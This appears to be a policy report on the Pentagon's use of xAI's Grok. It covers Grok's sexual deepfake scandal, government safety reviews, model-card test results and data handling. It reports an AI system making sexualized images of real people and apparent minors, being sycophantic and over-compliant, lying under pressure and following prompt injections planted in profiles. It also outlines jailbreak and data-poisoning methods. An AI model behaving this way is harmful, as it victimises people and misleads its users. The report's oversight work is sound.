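If Lim was right about the cause, Grok is unlikely to behave on GenAI.mil as it did on 8 July. Staff there use the model in an internal workspace rather than in a public thread where strangers compete to provoke it, and xAI would have no obvious reason to tell a government assistant to copy a user's tone.

A later failure shows that faults in Grok can be confined to one product. In August 2026 some users got paragraphs of gibberish from Grok, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed to a technical glitch. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's coverage, reported that the trouble seemed to affect only direct requests on Grok's own website, while the bot on X worked normally. A separate version of Grok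 is therefore not automatically safer than the public one on X.

Weaknesses in the model or its search tools would carry over to the Pentagon's version more easily than faulty instructions would. The Pentagon's December 2025 agreement promised users live information from X, where Grok later found and cited the Star Trek fan account and the apparent fake ayatollah. An analyst who relied on that feed could get a false answer even if the model's instructions were sound.

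xAI's control over its own changes is a further concern, and it doesn't depend on which layer failed. The May and July episodes followed a similar one in February 2025, when users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out. Three times in six months, then, a change inside xAI altered what Grok told the public, and by the company's own account none of the three was meant to happen as it did. House Democrats raised a related worry with Hegseth in July 2025, asking whether Musk could alter the government version by himself.

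People notice a bad change to Grok quickly on X, where thousands see its replies, but a reply on GenAI.mil normally goes to one person. Staff would presumably still report praise for Hitler to a supervisor within hours. A subtler slant in summaries or research could last for weeks unless somebody tests each update before staff get it and keeps checking afterwards.

Users could also still manipulate the X bot long after the 2025 repairs. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported that, about two weeks before Grok's launch on GenAI.mil in August 2026, the bot repeated inflammatory claims about Musk that users had planted in their profiles. Prompt injection means putting text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. The July 2025 bot had a similar weakness, because its answers followed the surrounding posts.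 Military staff don't write their prompts in a public thread, but they do work with files and web pages written by outsiders, where an attacker could also plant instructions.

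## What happened with Grok's sexual deepfakes?

A week after the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI, X gave users a new way to edit photographs with Grok. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to 29 December 2025. Over the next two weeks, people used it to make sexualized pictures of real women, and some of children, and Grok posted the results publicly.

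X users could easily alter a photo they saw by tagging Grok in a reply and asking for a change, such as different clothes. Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the person in the photo could see it too. Software for making fake nudes had existed for years, but users had to find it, and it didn't come with a large audience.

The trend grew quickly after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The feature was two days old when Musk posted, so use would probably have grown anyway, but his joke showed a huge audience what it could do.

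xAI had already been selling Grok as less prudish than its rivals. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* notes that the company had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. A company can allow adult material about invented people and still refuse to undress real ones. xAI's safeguards often failed to make that distinction.

### How many images were there?

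Warren (2026) quoted the best-known figures to Hegseth on 15 March: more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. They come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. Warren took them from the Times, which had published them alongside its own estimate.

CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, its researchers classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65 percent) as sexualized, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They judged that 101 of these showed children, then scaled both counts up to the full 4.6 million.

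A standard calculation gives the larger estimate a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way, which puts the total between roughly 2.97 and 3.03 million. The figure for children is much less exact, because each of the 101 images stands for about 231 in the full set. The same calculation gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

These margins allow only for chance in drawing the sample, not for mistakes in classifying the images. Such mistakes matter most for the count of children, since age is hard to judge from a picture. If the researchers wrongly put one image in every 1,000 into that group, 20 of the 101 images they counted there would be errors.

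The Times used two AI models to analyze 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, the other judged whether an image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, were probably sexualized images of women.

CCDH's estimate of three million covered men and children as well as women, and its period was two days longer than the one behind the Times's estimate of 1.8 million. Newswav reports that CCDH's count for women alone was almost two million, which is close to the Times's figure. That agreement is useful support for CCDH's count because the group and Musk are old opponents. He sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was pending when the estimates came out.

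Two smaller studies point to a similar scale. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or about 160,000 in the day. CCDH's total averages about 270,000 a day, and the Times's about 200,000.

The other study, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), covered about 20,000 Grok images that the European research group collected from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the peak. It reported that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing and 2 percent showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That 2 percent is four times CCDH's share for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and apparently also young people who were fully dressed. The group also found Nazi and ISIS material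 among the images, so the senators' two complaints about Grok overlapped.

All four counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Nobody outside the company could count what people made in private with Grok's app or website.

### Were the images pornographic or illegal?

Most of the three million images were probably neither nude nor pornographic. CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, a person in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or certain other sexual details. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably have qualified. The definition also did not require that the person be real or have refused consent, though the Times found many victims who were plainly real, from actresses to ordinary users.

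The bikini pictures are still harmful, because a woman whose coworkers see a fake picture of her in underwear has been humiliated whether or not it counts as pornography. But the law in most places treats such pictures differently from pornography, and anyone quoting the numbers should also keep the two separate.

The senators wrote in February of "deepfake pornography of children". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) went further and described all 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, the term for sexual images of children that are illegal to make or share. CCDH's figure doesn't support that description, because it is an estimate of sexualized images of people who looked like children, under a definition that included swimwear, and it doesn't show how many of the images were illegal.

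The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down such material, provides better evidence for the senators' charge. It found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Futurism also cites Wired's reporting that Grok's website was producing graphic sexual imagery of people who appeared to be children. The senators had good grounds to say that Grok could produce sexual images of children, though nobody has established how many of the images were pornographic or how many showed real, identifiable children.

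More figures came out in November 2026, when Oregon sued Musk's companies. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports from the state's complaint that xAI and X sent the US clearinghouse 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December 2025 and 220,234 in January. The near-doubling fits the timing of the scandal, but the reports cover every kind of suspected child exploitation on the companies' services, and their number can also rise because a company has started looking harder.

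Oregon says in the complaint that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI submitted from 2025 on, because the rest lacked information they needed.

### What did X and xAI do about it?

The first admission of a fault appeared on Grok's account by 3 January. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the post, which was about "lapses in safeguards" that "we" were "urgently fixing". It is unclear whether anyone at xAI wrote or approved it, so it is no better evidence than Grok's remark in July about "Elon's recent tweaks".

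X's spokespeople held users responsible. One told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the company had its highest engagement ever, but did not mention the images.

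X first restricted Grok's image tools on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), limiting their use on X to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that this sharply reduced the number of images. But subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could also edit images. Virginia, which sued on the same day as Oregon, later argued that the limit "simply made that generation profitable".

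That is a little unfair, because a subscriber is easier to identify and punish than someone with a throwaway account. But it was still a strange safeguard. A filter on the images Grok could generate would have dealt with the problem directly, and X did not announce one until 14 January, 16 days after the feature appeared.

On that day X said it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. When the Times checked about a week later, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The measures did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app was still undressing real people.

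The January measures worked fairly well against publicly visible sexualized images, but much less well against those the public couldn't see. Oregon says that in later tests, Grok also produced sexualized images in some circumstances.

The company gave its fullest defense on 23 November 2026, in reply to the two lawsuits. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said the people responsible had broken its rules by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had "acted promptly" once users found ways to misuse the tool. It also said its software screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and checks every image afterwards, but gave no figures for how often either check fails.

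Checking both the prompt and the finished image makes sense, since a harmless-sounding request can produce a harmful picture. The rest of the account fits the evidence less well. Grok could hardly have posted millions of sexualized images in 11 days if each had required an aggressive effort, and the Times describes people simply asking for them. Some people surely did try to get around the safeguards, and Virginia says that users openly traded tricks for doing so.

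Virginia's complaint also quotes instructions that xAI had published for Grok. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. The second instruction is reckless for a system that makes sexual pictures, even though people often use "girl" for adult women, because it favors treating people of uncertain age as adults.

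### Where do the investigations stand?

The senators were right in February that the images had led to "various investigations". By early December 2026, though, none of the main cases had produced a fine, a settlement or a finding that X or xAI broke the law.

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, blocking Grok in January in what OPB describes as temporary bans. Proving that a company failed in a legal duty takes far more evidence than blocking a service, which partly explains why the other cases have taken so long.

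Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. Three days later Ofcom called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. The law firm adds that Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also began an investigation.

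MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that Ofcom's investigation excludes xAI because the law limits what Ofcom can do about images that people create with a standalone chatbot. The investigation therefore concerns the spread of images on X, where the January restrictions worked best, and leaves out much of the private use that those restrictions missed.

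In February and March Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok from their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. On 14 October the regulator narrowed the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it had found a fault in X's age checks for pornography, which X fixed immediately. Ofcom has set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content, without clearing X of breaching them, to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but must first issue a provisional decision and hear X's reply.

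The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says it is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it built Grok's functions into its service. The Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026).

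The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, as IT-Online explains. That was before the scandal, so the fine was not a penalty for the images.

Vergnolle still treated the EU case as open on 3 December 2026. She found that none of the three yearly risk reports X has filed under the Act assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Any argument by X that Grok was a separate service looks weak, because people were using it by replying to posts on X. If the Commission agrees with her, X could be at fault for failing to consider the risk, regardless of how many of the images were illegal.

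State governments have taken most of the official action in the United States. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January and ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and distributing sexual deepfakes. According to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026), he cited a two-week-old state law on deepfake pornography but also credited the company for its first steps. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that a month later he was still asking xAI to confirm that the conduct had stopped. California has apparently neither sued nor settled since.

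Oregon and Virginia filed their lawsuits on 23 November 2026. Both use consumer protection law, so the central claim is that the companies misled people about how safe Grok was. That is probably easier to prove than a company's responsibility for each picture its users requested. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for every willful violation and Oregon wants the companies to give up their profits from the tool.

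Neither complaint should count as independent confirmation of the earlier reports, because both rely heavily on journalists' investigations, according to OPB. No court has tested the claims yet. Both attorneys general are Democrats, like the six senators, but American party politics doesn't explain the investigations in Britain and the EU.

### Does any of this apply to the Pentagon's version?

The deepfake problem applies directly to the Pentagon only if staff can make or edit images with Grok, and the Pentagon has not clearly said whether they can. The few features it advertised at the August launch were for written office work, which suggests that image tools were not a priority but doesn't establish that they are missing.

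Even with image tools, GenAI.mil would be unlikely to see a repeat of January's sexual deepfakes, because it has no public feed where the bot could post pictures and people using an employer's system for work can expect it to keep records. The realistic danger is smaller, such as a soldier making a fake picture of a colleague and sending it around a unit. The Pentagon could prevent this by leaving the image functions off, which would hardly affect the work of an acquisition official or a logistician. That makes the problem much easier to solve than bias in Grok's written answers, which nobody can simply switch off.

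The scandal is more useful as evidence about the supplier. xAI released a tool with an obvious potential for abuse, and its owner joked about it in public as the abuse spread. The company then tried a paywall before it announced a filter. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, the team responsible for preventing Grok's worst harms had only two or three people for most of 2025. If so, the slow response is unsurprising, and the team was presumably just as small when the Pentagon awarded xAI its contract that July.

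In xAI's favor, it did respond to pressure. The measures of 14 January came two days after Ofcom opened its case and in the same week that California opened one, and X fixed the age checks as soon as Ofcom pointed out the fault. The Pentagon has more leverage than either regulator had, because it can write its requirements into a contract and refuse to switch the product on until its own testers are satisfied. It would need those testers, because users could learn little from X's announcement on 14 January about how much Grok's app would still do.

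## What had the government's own reviewers said about Grok?

Reviewers in four government offices had raised concerns about Grok by February 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). The senators could not have drawn on the article, which appeared on 27 February, 18 days after their letter. The warnings came before the Pentagon agreed, in the week the article appeared, to allow Grok in classified settings, according to a passage from the article quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

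None of the four offices has published its findings. The Journal relied mostly on unnamed people familiar with them, though it quoted directly from one document, a GSA report. The unnamed sources may well be accurate, but they may also have been on the losing side of a dispute over which AI model to use.

### The NSA's classified review

The earliest review for which the Journal gives a date took place in November 2024, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers and processes electronic intelligence, examined several companies' language models. People familiar with the classified review said it found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Anthropic's Claude. They said the result deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

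The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so in one sense the department had already made the comparison the senators asked about. But it did so eight months before Grok praised Hitler and more than a year before the sexual deepfakes. The Journal's sources did not describe the "security concerns", which could have been about something other than offensive answers, such as a risk that outsiders could extract data from the system.

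The review's age is also a problem. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so the NSA must have examined Grok 2 or an earlier model. Grok 4 followed Grok 3 only four months later, according to Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*. By the time Grok reached GenAI.mil, the NSA's findings were 21 months old. The next version may have fixed a weakness in the model, but a weakness in how xAI protected its systems could have lasted much longer.

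### Why the CDAO turned Grok down

Under President Biden, the CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok. The same office awarded xAI its contract in July 2025. The earlier decision must have come before Biden left office on 20 January 2025, and therefore before Grok 3 was released.

The Journal's unnamed sources gave several reasons. They said that the data xAI had used to train Grok was hard to trace, that Grok did not follow federal standards for responsible AI, that its guardrails were weak, and that xAI had done too little red teaming.

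Testers who attack a chatbot in this way might disguise a forbidden request as fiction, spread it over a long conversation, or hide an instruction in a document the model has to summarize. They record which attacks work, the developer fixes the weaknesses, and the testers try again. There is no agreed standard for how much of this testing is enough, so "too little" is partly a matter of judgment.

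The complaint about data matters to a buyer because an agency that does not know what a model was trained on cannot easily check whether the material was reliable or whether someone had tampered with it.

The CDAO's refusal seems to conflict with the press reports Warren cited in 2025, which said that nobody had considered xAI for the Pentagon's contracts before March of that year. If the Journal's sources are right, officials had already considered Grok and rejected it. Both accounts could be true if the earlier decision was about using Grok in general and not about the later contracts.

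It is also unclear what changed the CDAO's mind. xAI had released two new models by July 2025, and a new administration wanted to adopt AI faster. But three days after the contract announcement, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had not issued a system card for the newer model, Grok 4, though the company said it had tested the model internally. A system card is the safety report that leading developers normally publish with a model. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August. The Pentagon may have seen xAI's test results privately before it signed.

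### What the GSA found

The GSA's initial conclusion about Grok was fairly favorable. After the July 2025 posts, the agency's AI safety team analyzed Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported problems, and tested for systematic bias. The office of the chief data officer then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines, an unnamed official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official did not say whether the team had reproduced the posts.

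The GSA report that the Journal quoted in February 2026 was much harsher. A team studying AI had sent it to the agency's top officials. The report said that Grok's safety failures went beyond rare or unusual situations and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". It probably concerned Grok 4 or its successor, Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025.

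A model is over-compliant if it does what the user asks when it ought to refuse, warn or correct. The most serious case is helping with something dangerous, but over-compliance can also spoil ordinary work. Suppose a staff officer has to move 600 soldiers to an exercise and asks for a timetable using 20 trucks. The attached file shows that each truck holds 20 people, so moving everyone in one trip would take 30 trucks. An over-compliant model would produce a timetable that leaves 200 soldiers without transport, instead of pointing out the mistake.

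"Unguarded configurations" presumably means Grok without protective instructions or filters. If so, the GSA's two conclusions are compatible, because the agency could have judged Grok 4 acceptable under its guidelines and unsafe without them. xAI's Grok 4 card gives this reading some support. It describes how the model behaved with a refusal policy in its system prompt, which suggests that the refusals depended partly on that policy.

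The GSA was also selling Grok to other agencies while keeping it off USAi, its own platform where federal employees can try different models. USAi didn't offer Grok when the 42-cent deal began in September 2025, and still didn't in February 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that safety concerns were the main reason. In the weeks before the Journal's article, someone told GSA officials to put xAI's logo on the site anyway, and they did, but visitors could only choose models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

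The concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of the GSA, according to Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, an account of the Journal's reporting. Wilkins writes that the agency saw Grok as too sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user, and too easy to manipulate. *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of other outlets' stories by the aggregator Particle.news, adds that Forst took the matter to the White House. It says chief of staff Susie Wiles then called xAI, which told her that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. This account is thirdhand, but it is the closest thing to a reply from xAI, because neither Musk nor the company responded to the Journal.

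### Is Grok easier to poison?

The Journal also reported that recent government testing had found Grok more susceptible than other models to data poisoning. Its sources were people who had reviewed Grok "in the government setting", and it did not name their agency.

Data poisoning means corrupting the information that a model learns from or relies on. An attacker might publish hundreds of web pages with the same false claim about a port's capacity, hoping that developers will collect them for training. The model may then repeat the claim to its users. According to The Stack, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, has said that models are especially vulnerable when developers take training data from public sources. That applies to practically every large chatbot, including Grok's rivals.

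It is unclear what the government's testers did. They would not normally be able to alter xAI's training data, so they may have given Grok manipulated documents or search results and checked whether its answers relied on them. If so, the finding matters a good deal for the live feed from X that the Pentagon promised in December 2025, because anyone with an account can post on X. A version of Grok that used only the department's own files would be much less exposed to such manipulation.

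### The memos and Matthew Johnson's departure

The Pentagon's responsible-AI team had sent memos about Grok's safety problems up its chain of command, questioning whether Grok was aligned with government ethics and standards. The Journal did not report when the memos were written or which version of Grok they covered, and it is unclear whether the team had tested Grok or was relying on other people's work.

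Matthew Johnson led that team as the department's chief of responsible AI. His division had issued the Pentagon's policy on generative AI and led its red teaming of the most advanced models, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*. The senators asked about both subjects, rules and testing.

Johnson stepped down about two weeks before the Journal's article, which puts his departure within days of the senators' letter. There is no sign that the letter led to it. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he felt safety and governance had become an afterthought in the department's push to expand AI. That complaint was about the whole programme, of which Grok was one part.

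Johnson did not confirm this. When the Journal contacted him, he pointed to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his team and wrote that it had been "continually faced with impossible situations". The phrase fits the sources' account, but it could equally describe long hours and too few staff.

Critics have sometimes mixed up these findings. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants Grok barred from federal systems, attributes the doubts about ethics standards to the GSA in its statement *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. The Journal attributed them to Johnson's team, so the statement makes the GSA's criticism look broader than it was in the Journal's account.

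### How officials replied

Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, said that the agency evaluates models rigorously, "including xAI, through a comprehensive internal review process". He added that the GSA had followed established procedures and would "keep it on schedule". He probably meant the Multiple Award Schedule, the GSA's catalog of products that agencies can buy, rather than a timetable. FedScoop had earlier found a mention of that catalog in xAI's service agreement.

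Gruenbaum was right that the GSA had a process. FedScoop reported in 2025 that the agency had developed its own red-teaming method, with standards for judging harm, and was studying whether models would spread hate speech. But the harsh report also came from inside the GSA. Gruenbaum did not say its findings were wrong or explain why they had not changed the decision to keep selling Grok.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies and said the department looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future". His statement did not address the reviews either. The launch came six months later, though nothing he said connects the delay to safety.

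Some officials also found Grok effective at imitating an adversary, for instance in war games, according to people familiar with the discussions. Over-compliance may help in that role, because the model would play an enemy without repeatedly objecting, but it would be a fault in an assistant that checks a supply plan.

Gregory Allen was one of the few critics who spoke to the Journal under their own names. He once worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy and now advises the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said he did not think Grok and Claude were "peers in performance" on everything that matters to the department. He was judging the models' ability, and xAI has released several new models since.

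### Do the findings still hold?

Tests of newer versions suggest that only some of the reviewers' complaints are out of date. Outsiders have mostly tested the public product. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from an American group that advises families on technology, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in January after tests of its app, website and X bot. The reasons included poor age checks, which hardly matter at the Pentagon.

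A study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, who tested how chatbots respond to users with delusions, is more relevant to the GSA's worry about sycophancy. The Guardian (2026) reported in April that Grok 4.1 was "extremely validating" of delusions and often added new material to them, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused and steered the conversation elsewhere. A model that builds on whatever the user believes would also accept the 20 trucks from a staff officer who has no delusions.

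xAI's own figures for Grok 4.1 point the same way. The company's sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to between 0.19 and 0.23 for Grok 4.1, depending on the mode, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also reports that the model answered 5 to 7 percent of requests that broke the company's safety policy, even when testers used no tricks. A failure rate like that on plain requests fits the GSA's view that the problem went beyond edge cases.

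The company's results for 2026 are much better. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August under the company's new name, reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04 percent. That is several hundred times lower than Grok 4.1's score, a drop so large that a change in the test probably explains part of it. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93 percent of harmful requests in a general test. In a hacking test, it complied with 6.9 percent of requests that were harmful or could serve either defense or attack, while three models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with between 22.8 and 35.7 percent. SpaceXAI designed the hacking test, but the result is still evidence that Grok is not always the most compliant model.

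Grok 4.6's safety results were mixed. In SpaceXAI's standard set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the success rate fell from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5 to 0.04 percent. But on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, it rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. The rate at which the model lied under pressure also rose, from 0.67 to 1.9 percent. These rates are still low. The lying test excludes answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, so its results can't be compared directly with the 43 to 49 percent that xAI reported for Grok 4 and 4.1.

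The complaint about red teaming is now the most outdated. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) says the company uses the model to generate attacks for training, and the August card covers tricks spread over long conversations. xAI also trains Grok to reason about what it should refuse. This training changes the model itself, so it at least addresses the weakness that the GSA described.

How far it fixes that weakness is less clear, because SpaceXAI ran its jailbreak tests with its normal safeguards on, whereas the GSA was apparently describing Grok without them. SpaceXAI adds filters for the most serious harms only "on some deployment surfaces", and neither it nor the Pentagon has said whether GenAI.mil is one of them.

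The CDAO's complaint about training data still looks largely valid. SpaceXAI says it trained Grok 4.6 on public data, data it generated, other data it had the rights to use, and records of programmers' work from the coding tool Cursor. A buyer could not trace a particular source from that description, though rival companies also keep many of their sources private. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an academic index of how much AI companies disclose, found that xAI did not directly answer a question about how it uses customers' data in training. The August card lists no test for data poisoning, so the company has not publicly answered that finding.

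xAI's written safety commitments are useful mainly as a statement of what it measures. In the framework it issued on 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) said it tracks both deception and sycophancy because they might make a model harder to control. An earlier version had set a limit of 50 percent on one measure of dishonesty. A week after publishing it, the company announced a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong. xAI argued that the risk was low because people would use the model for programming rather than as a general assistant. That is a reasonable argument about one product, but it also shows that the company was willing to go over its own limit.

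In spring 2026, GAO investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards of Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and obtained workable attack plans from all four, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The public summary labels the platforms only as A to D, so it can't be used to rank them.

A better comparison may eventually come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main team for testing commercial AI. In May 2026 xAI agreed to let CAISI examine its models before and after release, under a programme announced that month by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Rozen and Godoy's *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* lists corrupted training data among the risks that interest CAISI. NIST has published CAISI's assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but apparently none of Grok. CAISI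 has also agreed to help the GSA evaluate models for USAi, the site that had kept Grok off.

Test results for the public models should apply at least in part to the government version, because the company, now called SpaceXSI, tells agencies that they get "the same models" as its other customers. But the Pentagon has not said which model it installed in August 2026. Grok 4.6 was less than three weeks old at the time. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes safety upgrades in Grok 4.7, but that model came out on 21 September, three weeks after the Pentagon launch. If the department chose an older model that had already been through its security checks, the worse results from 2025 may be more relevant. Warren asked Hegseth in March whether he had required xAI to fix the problems that the GSA, the NSA and Johnson had raised.

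## Who could see what military users type into Grok?

The Pentagon can almost certainly read what its staff type into Grok, but there is no clear public answer on whether xAI can too. Service members were asking similar questions before the six senators did. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini on it, they wanted to know where their questions went, who could see them, and whether they would feed into commercial models. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports that the Pentagon office in charge of the site did not answer the outlet's detailed questions.

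### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a Space Force contracting official pastes notes on a rocket company's prices into Grok and asks for a summary. The notes are unclassified but sensitive, and the company competes with SpaceX. Some of what happens next is documented, some depends on the contract terms between the Pentagon and its supplier, and some is unknown.

The Air Force JAG Corps explains in *Large Language Models* that staff may handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) only on the department's own systems or on approved contractor systems. GenAI.mil qualifies, so the official may paste the notes there but not into the public Grok app.

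There is only partial documentation of where Grok processes the notes. The system has IL5 accreditation, which requires it to be kept separate from systems that serve the general public, but the Pentagon's launch announcement did not identify who runs the servers. A former defense official said that preparing a model for GenAI.mil involves security testing by the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's network, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). In 2024, the NSA reportedly found security concerns in a much older version of Grok. The results of the more recent testing are unknown.

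GenAI.mil certainly keeps some record of the request. The CDAO (2026) counted "tens of millions of prompts" in the site's first six months, and the Pentagon advertised "persistent projects" in its version of Grok, which would require stored text. In *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025), the Army told the owners of its AI systems to keep prompts and AI-written content as official records that auditors can trace. But that is an Army rule, and it is unknown how long GenAI.mil keeps a Space Force official's chat.

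Such a log can hold more than the prompt. GSA tells users of USAi, its own AI platform, that the information involved includes their uploaded documents, location, IP address, times of access and choice of model. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a similar notice for GenAI.mil, although a reservist told DefenseScoop that the site has a section on policies and terms of use.

Government administrators and investigators can presumably read the log, much as they can read military email. U.S. Army (2024) guidance advised commanders to monitor the use of generative AI carefully. Whether the supplier can read the log depends on its contract, which the Pentagon has not published.

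### What the supplier may do with the data

xAI's terms for other agencies give some idea of what it might have accepted. xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, in a version from June 2025, covers agencies that buy Grok through the GSA's catalog. It forbids training AI on government data unless the contracting officer agrees in writing, and it counts metadata, such as the time of a request, as government data.

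Under the same agreement, xAI deletes prompts and answers within 30 days unless an order sets a different period, the law requires xAI to keep them, or someone has flagged them as a possible breach of xAI's rules. A military customer's prompts are probably more likely than most to be flagged, because ordinary staff work mentions weapons. Because of the 30-day limit, an agency that must preserve records would have to keep its own copy.

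The agreement lets xAI create "de-identified" data from a customer's use of Grok and keep it for its own business purposes. Even with names removed, this data could in principle reveal a sudden rise in questions about one port. xAI may also share confidential information with employees, contractors and affiliates who need it and have promised in writing to protect it. That could include an engineer who needs to read the contracting official's notes to fix a fault.

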